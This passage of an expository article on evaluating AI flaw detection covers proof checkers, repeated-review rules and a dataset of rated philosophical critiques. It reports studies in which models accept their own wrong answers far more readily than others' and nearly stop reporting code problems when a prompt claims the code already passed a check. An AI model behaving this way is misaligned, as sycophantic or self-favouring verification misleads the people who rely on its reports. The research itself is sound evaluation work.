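With s = 0.5 and eight independent runs, the chance that a flawed text receives eight no-flaw verdicts is about 0.004. But s would also be 0.5 if the model always found half of the flaws and never found the other half. A randomly chosen flawed text would then have a 50% chance of receiving eight no-flaw verdicts, the same as its chance of receiving a no-flaw verdict in a single run.

More generally, each flawed text has its own clearance rate p, the share of runs in which the model clears it. The chance that a randomly chosen flawed text is cleared in all of k runs is the average of pᵏ across texts. This is never lower than sᵏ and can be much higher. If the model clears half of the flawed texts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, s is still 0.5, but the chance of eight clearances in eight runs is about 22%.

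Suppose that half of all texts are flawed and that, on each run, the model clears every sound text and half of the flawed ones. If every flawed text has an independent 50% chance of being cleared on each run, a text cleared eight times has a 0.4% chance of being flawed (0.004 / 1.004). If the model instead always clears the same half of the flawed texts and always catches the rest, the chance is 33% (0.5 / 1.5), the same as after one run. Models also report flaws in some sound texts, so fewer sound texts pass every run as the number of runs grows. This matters for proof checkers that accept a proof only when repeated reviews find no error.

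The formula sᵏ can fail even when all texts are equally hard, if the runs influence one another or share a source of randomness. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) compares a model's answers with independent draws at each question's pass rate. The comparison rejected independence in three experiments with a shared random seed or prompt. An evaluator can reduce this problem by starting a new session with a new seed for every run, but the formula can still fail if some texts are harder than others.

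Differences in difficulty had a large effect in SPOT, where o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single run. If every error were equally findable, four runs together would find

1 − 0.816⁴ ≈ 56%

but they found only 37.8%. Some of this gap comes from the reused and manipulated images, which o3 never detected. However, Son and colleagues also report results for the 48 errors that a reader can detect from the text alone. o3's recall on these was 34.6% per run, which would give about 82% after four runs if they were equally findable. The observed figure was 61.1%.

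Both overall figures would fit a simple description in which o3 has no chance of finding 58% of the errors and a 44% chance per run of finding each of the remaining 42%. Other descriptions would fit too, but if this one is right, a hundred runs of o3 would still miss more than half of the errors. These figures count missed errors, but an evaluator could do the same calculation with no-flaw verdicts.

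*PROBE* (2026) describes ten runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, searched the same code for bugs. The runs shared a core set of findings, but many other findings appeared in only one run. Some findings were false alarms, so a finding that appears only once may be a real bug that the model usually misses or a mistake that it rarely makes.

A different model might catch flaws that the first never finds. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) uses an older software engineering test, named after Knight and Leveson, to check whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. An evaluator could apply the same idea to no-flaw verdicts. If two models each clear 40 of the same 100 flawed texts and their misses are unrelated, they should have about 16 cleared texts in common. If they have 35 in common, the second model adds little protection.

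### How to report inconsistent verdicts

A model that wavers on every text can have the same average false no-flaw rate as one that always misses the same flaws. The simplest figure that helps tell them apart is the share of texts that the model cleared in some runs but not in others. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gives an example from a related task, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which of two answers to a question was better. It judged each of 50 pairs ten times, with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. For 40 pairs, the verdict was the same in all ten runs. For the other 10, two runs picked at random disagreed about a third of the time.

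The share of texts that get mixed verdicts depends on the number of runs, so an evaluator should report both. A text that a model clears 90% of the time will get mixed verdicts in 27% of three-run tests and 65% of ten-run tests. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, ran each model three times and reported the share of proofs on which all three verdicts agreed. Small models trailed the best ones by up to about 10% in accuracy but by up to about 25% in consistency, so someone who looked only at average accuracy would underestimate how much the small models' verdicts vary between runs.

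A consistent verdict can still be wrong, because a model can miss the same flaw every time. An evaluator should also show how clearance rates vary across the flawed texts. In this invented example, two models each read 20 flawed texts eight times, and both have a false no-flaw rate of 50%.

| Runs that cleared the text | Model A: number of texts | Model B: number of texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 10 |
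| 2 of 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 of 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 of 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 of 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 of 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 10 |

The evaluator can use such a table to estimate how often several runs would all clear a text, without assuming that the texts are equally hard. If a model cleared a text in c of R runs, the chance that k of those runs picked at random all cleared it is C(c, k) / C(R, k), in the same notation as SPOT's formula for confidence. Averaged over the 20 texts, the chance that three runs all cleared a text is about 11% for model A and 50% for model B. Eight runs can't show that a model is unable to find a flaw, because a text with a 90% clearance rate would be cleared in all eight runs 43% of the time.

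Significance tests also have to treat each text, rather than each repeated run, as one observation. In the single-author preprint *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) compared AI code reviewers on eight cases with planted defects and ran each reviewer three times per case. One reviewer found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. If the runs were independent, the difference would be significant (p = 0.017). Counted by case, the better reviewer won five and tied three, so the difference is not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625).

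The three runs on a case tended to agree. Kwon tested four reviewers, and in 21 of the 32 reviewer-case pairs, the reviewer found the defect in all three runs or in none. About 14 such pairs would be expected if all the cases were equally hard for a given reviewer. Kwon concludes that the study needed more cases (12 to 25) rather than more runs.

An evaluator can calculate an interval by repeatedly drawing texts at random from the test set, with replacement, and keeping all the runs of each text together. The interval spans the middle 95% of the rates from these draws. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used 20,000 such draws to study how often a judge model changes its verdicts.

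### Separating variation between runs from variation between prompts

People asking about the same text rarely use the same words, so evaluators also need to know how much the prompt affects the verdict. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had six models review 984 papers submitted to language-processing conferences. The five prompts ranged from a bare request for a review to detailed guidelines with the persona of a strict senior reviewer. Four of the models reviewed each paper three times with each prompt.

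The researchers compared the models' overall scores with human reviewers' scores on a scale from 1 to 5. A model's average error varied by about 0.02 between runs with the same prompt, but by up to about 0.25 between prompts. The choice of prompt therefore affected average error much more than chance did.

Chance also has a large effect on the score of a single paper. In 40.5% of cases, at least one of the three runs gave a different score from the others, and in 22.1% the scores were more than half a point apart. This is hard to see in the averages because scores rise and fall about equally often. When Qwen3.6-35B scored the same unedited papers repeatedly, 27% ended with a higher score and 28% with a lower one. The researchers' most effective editing procedure raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% rose without any edits. Similarly, an author who revises an argument and then gets a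 no-flaw verdict might have got one without the revision.

The measured inconsistency also depends on the answer scale. With a prompt that allowed half points, Qwen's scores differed for 79% of papers, but by more than half a point for only 20%. With a prompt that required whole numbers, they differed for 61%, always by at least a full point. A no-flaw verdict is even coarser and can hide changes that a stated probability would show. For example, a model may be 55% sure that a text is sound in one run and 95% sure in the next, and report no serious flaw both times.

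*Review Arcade* compares prompts by their average errors, which doesn't show how many individual verdicts a new prompt changes. Yorke's method does. GPT-4.1 judged which of two fixed answers was better for 500 questions, under eight sets of instructions, and Yorke ran each set at least twice. The effect of changing the instructions is

excess = share of verdicts that differ between the two prompts − average share that change when each prompt is rerun

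Even at temperature zero, rerunning the default prompt changed 21.2% of the verdicts, though the overall score moved by only about one point. When Yorke reran a prompt that put accuracy first, 19.3% changed. Switching from the default prompt to the accuracy-first prompt changed 26.9%, about 6.7 percentage points more than the average of the two rerun rates. About three quarters of the changes seen after switching prompts would therefore have occurred without the new wording.

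Asking for a verdict without any reasoning had a much larger effect, although that prompt also left out some other instructions. It changed 41.6% of the verdicts, an excess of 28.2 points. Its verdicts were also far more repeatable than the default prompt's, with only 5.6% changing on a rerun. An evaluator choosing prompts for consistency would have preferred it, but the test had no correct answers to show whether its verdicts were better.

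### Wording that makes no-flaw verdicts more or less common

Naik and colleagues tested how the wording of a prompt affects the number of flawed proofs that a model accepts. They asked models whether proofs of competition problems were correct, and compared the answers with experts' grades. When instructed to check every step strictly, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected many correct ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and on flawed ones, fell by 27.3%.

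Asking a model to explain its verdict can also change the verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether programs met their requirements. On one set of programs, asking for an explanation as well cut the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to 0, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) attributes wrong rejections like these to prompts that ask a model to explain and fix the code, because the model then tends to assume there is a defect.

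Prompts can also make false no-flaw verdicts more common. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested whether models could find "code smells", which are signs of poor design. When the prompt claimed that the code had already passed an automatic check, both models tested almost stopped reporting smells. Under misleading prompts, Llama 3.1's recall for overlong functions fell from 50% to near zero. Llama 3.1 is an old model, and newer ones may resist such claims better. Still, when asking a model for a verdict on an argument, it is safer not to say that colleagues have already approved it.

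Different prompts lead a model to different flaws, so using several may catch errors that repeated runs of one prompt would miss. Naik and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that help GPT-OSS-120B, a small open-weight model, name the errors in 140 flawed proofs. Together, the 12 resulting prompts caught all but three of the errors (all but five, according to the paper's introduction). The strictest prompt alone caught 108.

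Part of this gain may come simply from making 12 attempts, and the search selected the prompts using the same 140 proofs. A fairer test would use new proofs and compare the 12 prompts with 12 runs of the strictest one. It would also need to include correct proofs, because some of these prompts produced false alarms on up to 37.3% of them.

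## Proof checkers that accept a proof when repeated reviews find no error

A common way to combine several independent reviews of a mathematical proof is to reject the proof if any review reports an error, so a proof passes only if every review finds no flaw. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this pessimistic verification in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*.

### Why one objection is enough

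Suppose half of the proofs are bad, and each review independently catches the error in a bad proof 40% of the time and wrongly objects to a good proof 3% of the time. The rules then compare as follows.

| Rule | Bad proofs accepted | Good proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 60% | 3% | 38% |
| Majority of five reviews | 68% | under 0.1% | 41% |
| One objection in five rejects | 8% | 14% | 8% |
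| One objection in eight rejects | 2% | 22% | 2% |

A majority vote doesn't help here, because each review is more likely to miss the error than to find it. The strict rule rejects the proof if even one review finds the error, but it also rejects a correct proof if any review reports an error by mistake.

Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern on human-graded olympiad solutions. Majority voting barely changed a checker's performance, while rejecting a solution after a single objection improved it steadily as they added reviews. In their best version, the model checks the whole proof, then concentrates on each half and then each quarter, stopping once it finds an error. With up to seven checks per solution, GPT-5-mini rejected about 82% of the flawed solutions, up from about 66% with a single check. The share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

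In some of the apparent mistakes, the checker had found an error that the graders missed. Huang and colleagues re-examined 20 solutions that the graders had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine of them and a minor error in another nine. Only two of its objections were unfounded. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were unfounded, so the strict rule is much more likely to reject correct proofs when the checker is weak. The re-examination focused on rejected solutions. If the graders also missed errors in solutions that the checker accepted, its true false no-flaw rate is higher than the measured one.

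Reviewers unfamiliar with a field can raise unfounded objections. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), models often mistake a specialty's harmless notation for a flaw. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a checker that rejects a solution only after an independent check confirms the reported error. This should prevent some good proofs from being rejected, but it doesn't catch errors that no review reports.

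### Five clean reviews in an olympiad solver

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had already used the rule in a system that writes proofs. A model drafts a solution and tries to improve it. A verifier then lists critical errors and gaps in the justification, an optional step removes mistaken objections, and the model revises its solution. The system accepts a solution only after the verifier passes it five times in a row.

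With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That is good evidence that the whole procedure can produce correct proofs, but it doesn't show how far to trust five clean reviews. For that, we would need to know how many wrong proofs also received five clean reviews. Huang and Yang say they have no quantitative results on the verifier. Their impression from long use was that it seldom missed a critical error, and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. Extra runs help if the misses are random, but not if the model can't recognize the error at all.

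Repeated revision also raises the chance of accepting a bad proof. Suppose a bad proof has a 1% chance of passing all five reviews. If the system tries 20 different bad versions, there is an 18% chance that at least one passes. An author who keeps rewriting an argument until a model stops objecting runs the same risk.

### Eight reviews compared with human judgment

In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) measured how often people agree with a unanimous verdict. They trained models on textbook proofs and tested them on 300 textbook problems, most of which asked for a proof. GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed each solution eight times, and a solution passed only if no review found a substantive error. Luna had a reference solution for comparison, but its instructions allowed other valid methods.

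The researchers then had mathematicians judge 600 of the solutions, 100 from each of six subjects. They aimed to pick equal numbers of solutions with eight, seven, one to six and zero clean reviews. The mathematicians saw the same reference solutions as Luna but not its verdicts. They labeled each solution as fully correct, correct apart from a harmless defect, substantively wrong or impossible to judge. The first two labels counted as acceptance. One expert labeled all 600, another independently labeled 180, and a third settled disagreements and doubtful cases.

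| Reviews that found no error | Estimated share of all solutions | Accepted by people (95% interval) | Substantive error according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 91.3% (86.4–94.8%) | 7.5% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 68.4% (60.5–75.6%) | 30.2% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 22.1% (15.9–29.4%) | 76.4% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 2.8% (0.9–6.4%) | 96.4% |

The human acceptance rates form a calibration curve for no-flaw verdicts. People accepted the proof about 91% of the time when all eight reviews were clean, and 68% of the time when one contained an objection. Using the share of clean reviews as a probability would give 100% and 87.5%, which is overconfident in both cases.

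The researchers sampled the groups in equal numbers, so they had to weight the results to represent all the solutions. Solutions with seven clean reviews made up a quarter of the intended sample but only 7.8% of the total. Weighting the three rejected groups equally would suggest that people accept about 31% of the solutions the checker rejected, while weighting them by their shares of all solutions gives 18.1%.

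Fang and colleagues report a "false-acceptance rate" of 8.7%, which they define as the share of accepted proofs that people rejected (100% − 91.3%). The name suggests a different measure, the share of bad proofs that the checker accepted. Readers need the rate as Fang and colleagues define it when a checker reports no flaw, though it changes with the share of checked proofs that are bad.

We can also use the table to roughly estimate the share of bad proofs that the checker accepted. Proofs that the checker accepted but people rejected make up 42.3% × 8.7%, or about 3.7% of all solutions, and people rejected about 52% of all solutions. The checker therefore accepted about 7% of the bad proofs, and by a similar calculation it rejected about 21% of the good ones. The 7% and the 8.7% are close only because about half of the proofs were bad. If nine in ten had been bad, the same checker would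 have been wrong about 44% of the proofs it accepted.

If the checker also accepted proofs with seven clean reviews, the share of good proofs it accepts would rise from about 79% to 90%, and the share of bad ones from about 7% to 12%.

These estimates rely on the group shares in the table, which are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The best model in the main comparison had 43.9% of its solutions accepted and the untrained base model 13.3%, so an average of 42.3% across all the models seems too high. If the true share is lower, the checker accepted fewer of the bad proofs and rejected more of the good ones than estimated. The 91.3% doesn't depend on the group shares. The paper reports an interval of 6.3% to 11.5% for the remaining 8.7%, but its interval for the 91.3% implies 5.2% to 13.6%. The wider interval is about right for 150 solutions.

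The human judgments are also imperfect. When two experts independently judged the same solution, they agreed 89.4% of the time on whether to accept it, so some of the proofs counted as wrongly accepted may be sound. When both rejected a solution, they chose the same step as the first error only 53% of the time. Luna also had a reference solution, which probably made errors easier to find. A model checking a new argument wouldn't have one, so its unanimous verdict could be less reliable.

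### Theoria's certified answers

A checker can review each step of a proof separately instead of repeatedly reviewing the whole proof. In *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026), a model rewrites each solution as a series of states that list what has been established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Other models judge whether the justification supports the whole change. If a proof divides by x, for example, the claim that x isn't zero needs its own justification. A filter can overrule objections it classifies as pedantic. Theoria certifies the answer if every step passes, possibly after repairs, and otherwise declines to certify it.

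Theoria certified answers to 105 of 185 difficult questions, a coverage of 56.8%. Of the certified answers, 96 matched the answer key, for a certified precision of 91.4% (95% interval 84.5% to 95.4%). On a second set of 65 science questions, it certified 34 answers, of which 33 were correct.

Much of the high precision comes from the model that wrote the answers, which got 155 of the 185 questions (83.8%) right before any checking. Theoria certified 8 of the 30 wrong answers, or about 27%, and declined to certify 58 of the 155 correct ones. A checker can therefore have high certified precision and still pass a substantial share of wrong answers. A bad argument can also reach the right answer, so matching the answer key doesn't prove that a certified argument is sound.

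Saldivar and Slivinski also report a "favorable" precision of 100%, which gives credit for defensible disagreements with the answer key. That seems too generous, because on one of the nine disputed answers, their own panel of four models voted for the key's answer both times, 3–0 and then 4–0.

A much simpler check did about as well. The researchers asked Claude Opus for a single overall judgment and told it to abstain if uncertain, and 134 of the 148 answers it certified were right (90.5%). Theoria did better on 95 proofs with one planted error each. It caught 90 of the errors, while an overall judgment by GPT-5.5 caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden premises, where Theoria caught 29 of 32 and GPT-5.5 caught 20.

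Theoria thus passed about 5% of the planted errors but 27% of the naturally wrong answers. Misread questions could explain part of the gap, though the two sets also differ in other ways. If the first state has "at least" where the problem has "at most", every later step can be justified even though the answer is wrong. One of Theoria's judges checks for such misreadings, but Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that it can miss subtle ones.

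### Models that check their own answers

In Huang and Yang's system, the same model writes and checks the proof. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on questions about medical images. Six small open-weight models answered the questions, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh session. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the model accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than it rejected right ones.

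To test whether the models were lenient towards all wrong answers or especially towards their own, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easily other models accepted each writer's errors, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. At those odds, a model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

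Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much. When the original answer was wrong, the new answer matched it or was compatible with the same error 79.0% of the time. A model can repeat a mistake for the same reason even in a fresh session, where it can't see its earlier reasoning.

The 71.0% figure is a poor guide to how proof checkers behave, because these models were small and many of the questions depended on seeing a fine detail in an image. In a smaller comparison, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. A written proof also gives the checker steps to examine that a short answer lacks.

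The finding that models favor their own errors is more likely to apply to proofs, though there is less evidence for this. *QED* (2026) describes a system for proving open problems that first used the same model as prover and checker, in separate calls. The paper reports that the model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, but doesn't give a rate.

Some evidence also suggests that proof checkers err towards acceptance. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 solutions on which its checker and GPT-5.4 disagreed. The checker was wrong about 13, including 10 incomplete solutions that it had accepted. This comparison leaves out any errors that both models missed. By contrast, the eight-review checker rejected good proofs at a higher rate than it accepted bad ones, so a strict rule can outweigh a checker's leniency.

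Repeated reviews don't always catch errors when a model checks its own work. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro solve the six problems of the 2025 olympiad in a loop with twelve parallel reviews. Human graders gave the final proofs 2, 0, 6, 5, 4 and 0 points out of 7. The researchers count the cost of each problem up to the point where the loop accepted a proof, which suggests that it accepted all six, although none received full marks.

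### Errors that every reviewer misses

The eight-review results suggest that Luna has a blind spot, even though a different model wrote the proofs. By the table's estimates, about 60% of the bad proofs had no clean reviews, 5% had seven and 7% had eight. If all bad proofs were equally hard to catch and the reviews were independent, the 60% would imply that each review clears a bad proof about 6% of the time, and fewer than one in a billion would pass all eight. The 7% that did pass probably include some errors that Luna almost never notices, along with some sound proofs that people rejected by mistake.

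More reviews can't catch an error that none of the reviewers can see, but they give a good proof more chances to be wrongly rejected. Suppose that, in the example at the start, 5% of the bad proofs have an error that no review can detect. After eight reviews, about 8% of the accepted proofs are bad, instead of 2%. After 50 reviews, 19% are bad, because the rule still accepts 5% of the bad proofs but only 22% of the good ones. In practice, the reviews would often repeat the same mistaken objections, so the share of good proofs accepted would fall more slowly.

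Using a different model helps only if it misses different errors. Saldivar and Slivinski warn that judges trained on the same data may share a false belief about a cited theorem. They compared Theoria with overall judgments by Claude Opus and by an OpenAI model. Each method certified 105 answers. At least one method certified a wrong answer on 15 questions, but all three did so on only two. Certifying only the answers that all three accepted raised precision to 97% but reduced the number of certified answers to 67, including the two wrong ones.

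## Philosophical arguments, where people disagree about which objections are serious

A step in a proof is right or wrong, and experts who check it carefully usually agree which. An objection to a philosophical argument, however, can be correct but minor, or devastating if it works but open to dispute. Utilitarianism, for example, is the view that we should do whatever brings about the most good overall. One objection is that it recommends sacrificing one person to save five in cases where this seems wrong. This challenges the view's central claim, but it relies on an intuition that many utilitarians reject. Another objection is that the theory has problems when the amount of good is infinite. This is hard to dispute, but someone who defends utilitarianism only for finite cases can ignore it.

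*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses these two objections to explain why it rates arguments instead of conclusions. Nobody can certify whether utilitarianism is true, but its supporters and opponents can often agree on how much an objection weakens a particular defence of it.

Expert agreement about objections solves at most half of the problem of testing no-flaw verdicts. If experts agree that an objection refutes a text, the evaluator has a text with a serious flaw. But if they know only of weak objections, the evaluator still doesn't have a text known to have no serious flaw, because someone may later think of a better objection.

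### How the critiques were collected and rated

The dataset, which the researchers posted in July 2026, has 442 positions and 951 critiques of them. Each position is a text that defends a view on a subject such as ethics, decision theory, politics or AI safety. Most came from books (168) and from magazines, blogs and forums (108). Language models wrote 68, 41 came from students' coursework, and the rest were handwritten or came from other datasets.

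Models wrote 478 of the critiques. The researchers generated many, had their best model judges rate them, and mostly added those on which the judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly. This selection makes the set harder for models than a random sample would be.

Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and five other people rated some of them. Each rating has seven parts, all from 0 to 1:

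- Centrality: how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims
- Correctness: what share of the critique is true
- Clarity: how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means
- Dead weight: how much of the critique adds nothing to its case
- Single issue: whether the critique keeps to one point
- Overall: how good the critique is, all things considered

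Centrality times strength measures how far the critique refutes the position. A product of 0.25 means a fully convinced reader should lose a quarter of their confidence. Correctness is separate, because a critique can be entirely true without weakening the position, or make several mistakes and still refute it with one good point. If a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst, so the ratings tend to favour the position's author.

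Anyone who reuses the dataset should check which version they have. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 287 positions with 763 human-written critiques, which matches neither of the other versions described. The original has at most 473 human-written critiques (951 − 478), and the larger release described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) has 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. Dhoot and colleagues may have used a subset or an intermediate version.

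### An objection that a model misjudged

One position claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think is impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The position's author says that both premises are purely descriptive, since one reports a belief and the other says that some beliefs are true.

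One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three people rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. The word appears there only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone can accept that she has this belief without accepting that anybody ought to do anything, just as we can say that a child believes in ghosts without believing in them ourselves.

Another critique objects to the second premise. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then we ought to do whatever she believes we ought to do. That is a moral claim, so the argument needs an "ought" among its premises after all. The same three people rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

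Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the bad critique 0.9 overall. It reasoned that the first premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues describe reaching a wrong conclusion after little thought, as the model did here, as a fairly typical failure. They found that showing models examples of rated critiques made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

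The example also shows how easily an evaluator could overstate flaw recall. If the answer key describes the flaw only as a hidden "ought" in the premises, a grader might credit both critiques, although one of them identifies the wrong premise. The key needs to specify which premise is at fault and why.

### How far the raters agreed

To compare two people's ratings of the same critique, Cooper and colleagues take a weighted average of the gaps between them:

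gap = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute difference between the two ratings. If the person rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, only the clarity and overall terms count. For the bad critique of the "ought" argument, the gap between Opus 4 and Cooper is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73, about three times the model's average gap.

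Caspar Oesterheld and Cooper both rated 209 of the critiques, and their ratings differed by 0.139 on average. On the same critiques, the ratings from GPT-5, the best model in the original study, differed from Cooper's by 0.208. Two other raters were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was.

In a separate test, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours, and were told to change a rating only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. Afterwards, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less. The raters may have agreed partly because they influenced one another during the long discussion, and four of the six wrote the paper together, so a different group might agree less.

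Stronger evidence comes from Cooper's recheck of most of her ratings before the discussion, which she did without seeing other people's. Her average gap from the group's final ratings fell from 0.123 to 0.077, so more than a third of the gap seems to have come from oversights rather than a different philosophical outlook. She could see some models' ratings while rechecking, but thought they helped little.

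Three disagreements stayed large. One was about how to interpret a text. Another was about the position that lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can. The critique is that it is odd to call a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. How well this works depends on whether the reader shares the intuition, and the raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. More careful reading can't settle a disagreement like this, so an evaluator has to either leave such cases out or accept that some labels are uncertain.

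### Models that can rank objections but not grade them

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether models can tell which of two critiques of the same position is better. To calculate the ranking error, they weighted each wrong answer by the difference between Cooper's ratings of the two critiques.

| Model | Ranking error | Average gap from Cooper's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
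| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| o3 | 0.094 | 0.236 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 0.338 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | not reported |

Random ratings should get half of the comparisons wrong, so GPT-5's error means it got roughly 23% wrong, weighted by importance (0.080 / 0.346). The ranking errors are uncertain by about 0.02 either way, so the top few models may be equally good. Extended reasoning made little difference. It lowered Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112.

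The models were much worse at giving the right rating. Cooper's overall ratings average a little over 0.3, and only a few of the leading models had a lower mean squared error than rating every critique at that average would give. A model with this problem might correctly rank one objection as more damaging than another, yet still misjudge whether either is serious. Some critiques can also be ranked by style, because model-written ones are mostly weak and the researchers' own long ones are almost always strong.

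Newer models have improved, but the published scores don't show whether this problem has gone away. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, the current score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average human rating, times 100. A model that rated every critique 0.3 too high would therefore get the same score as one that rated them all correctly. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model could realistically score at most about 85 because the human ratings are noisy. In August 2026, the best models were still well below that.

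An evaluator can also check stated confidence without human ratings. One of the group's other benchmarks tests whether a model's probabilities on conceptual questions are consistent. For example, if a model assigns a 60% probability to an argument's first premise being true, it would be inconsistent to assign 70% to both premises being true. A model can pass such a test and still be poorly calibrated, but if it often fails, its probabilities can't be well founded.

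### Turning ratings into a count of false no-flaw verdicts

No one appears to have used this dataset to test models' claims that an argument has no serious flaw. The models rated objections that someone else had written, which doesn't show whether the models would have thought of those objections themselves. But an evaluator could give a model only the position, ask whether it has a serious flaw, and count "no" as false if the raters know of a serious objection.

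Whether a model is wrong to claim that an argument has no serious flaw depends on what "serious" means. One position in the dataset is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households with compensation if housing quotas fail. One critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. All four raters gave this critique a centrality of 1, but they rated its strength at 0.20, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.70. They disagreed about how much someone proposing this policy would already have taken the objection into account. If an objection is serious when centrality times strength is at least 0.4, a model that found no serious flaw would be wrong according to three of the four raters' scores, but only one if the threshold is 0.6.

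The same calculation works for the other three positions whose ratings appear above or in the researchers' examples.

| Position | Objection | Centrality × strength, by rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can derive "ought" from "is" | The second premise is a moral claim | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lack of money doesn't reduce freedom | Two people who can't walk seem equally unfree to walk | 0.30, 0.70, 0.70, 0.83 | 0.63 |
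| Districts should match ethnic proportions | People have a right to choose where they live | 0.20, 0.45, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Approval voting is a good alternative to traditional systems | Voters still have to think strategically | 0.21, 0.28, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.28 |

Two hypothetical models each report no serious flaw in three of these positions. Model A objects only to the "ought" argument and model B only to approval voting, and each makes the objection in the table. The ratings are real, but the counts are only an illustration.

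| Threshold | Positions with a serious objection | False no-flaw verdicts, model A | False no-flaw verdicts, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 3 (75%) | 3 (75%) |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 (67%) | 3 (100%) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 (50%) | 2 (100%) |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 (0%) | 1 (100%) |

Raising the threshold cannot increase the number of false no-flaw verdicts, but the rate can rise or fall because fewer positions count as flawed. The two models look equally good at the lowest threshold but very different at the highest. An evaluator should therefore choose the main threshold before testing and also report results for several others.

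A cutoff for the product of centrality and strength would be more reliable than separate cutoffs for each. Suppose a serious objection needs a centrality of at least 0.5 and a strength of at least 0.6. The critique of approval voting would count under one rater's scores (0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength) but not under another's (0.34 and 0.94), although both thought it refuted about a third of the position. They disagreed about whether the critique makes a modest point well or a bigger point less well. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they advise against using either rating alone.

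The overall rating isn't ideal for this purpose either, because it also reflects how well the critique is written, which doesn't affect how serious the flaw is.

A real test should use the most damaging critique of each position, which may not be in the table. It would also need controls. A position whose known objections all fall below the threshold is a poor control, because many positions in the dataset have only one critique or only bad ones. If a model reports a serious flaw in one of these, someone has to rate the new objection before counting it as a false alarm. Cooper and colleagues report that a model can rate objections fairly accurately if it first sees three rated critiques of the same position.

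### Counterexamples to definitions

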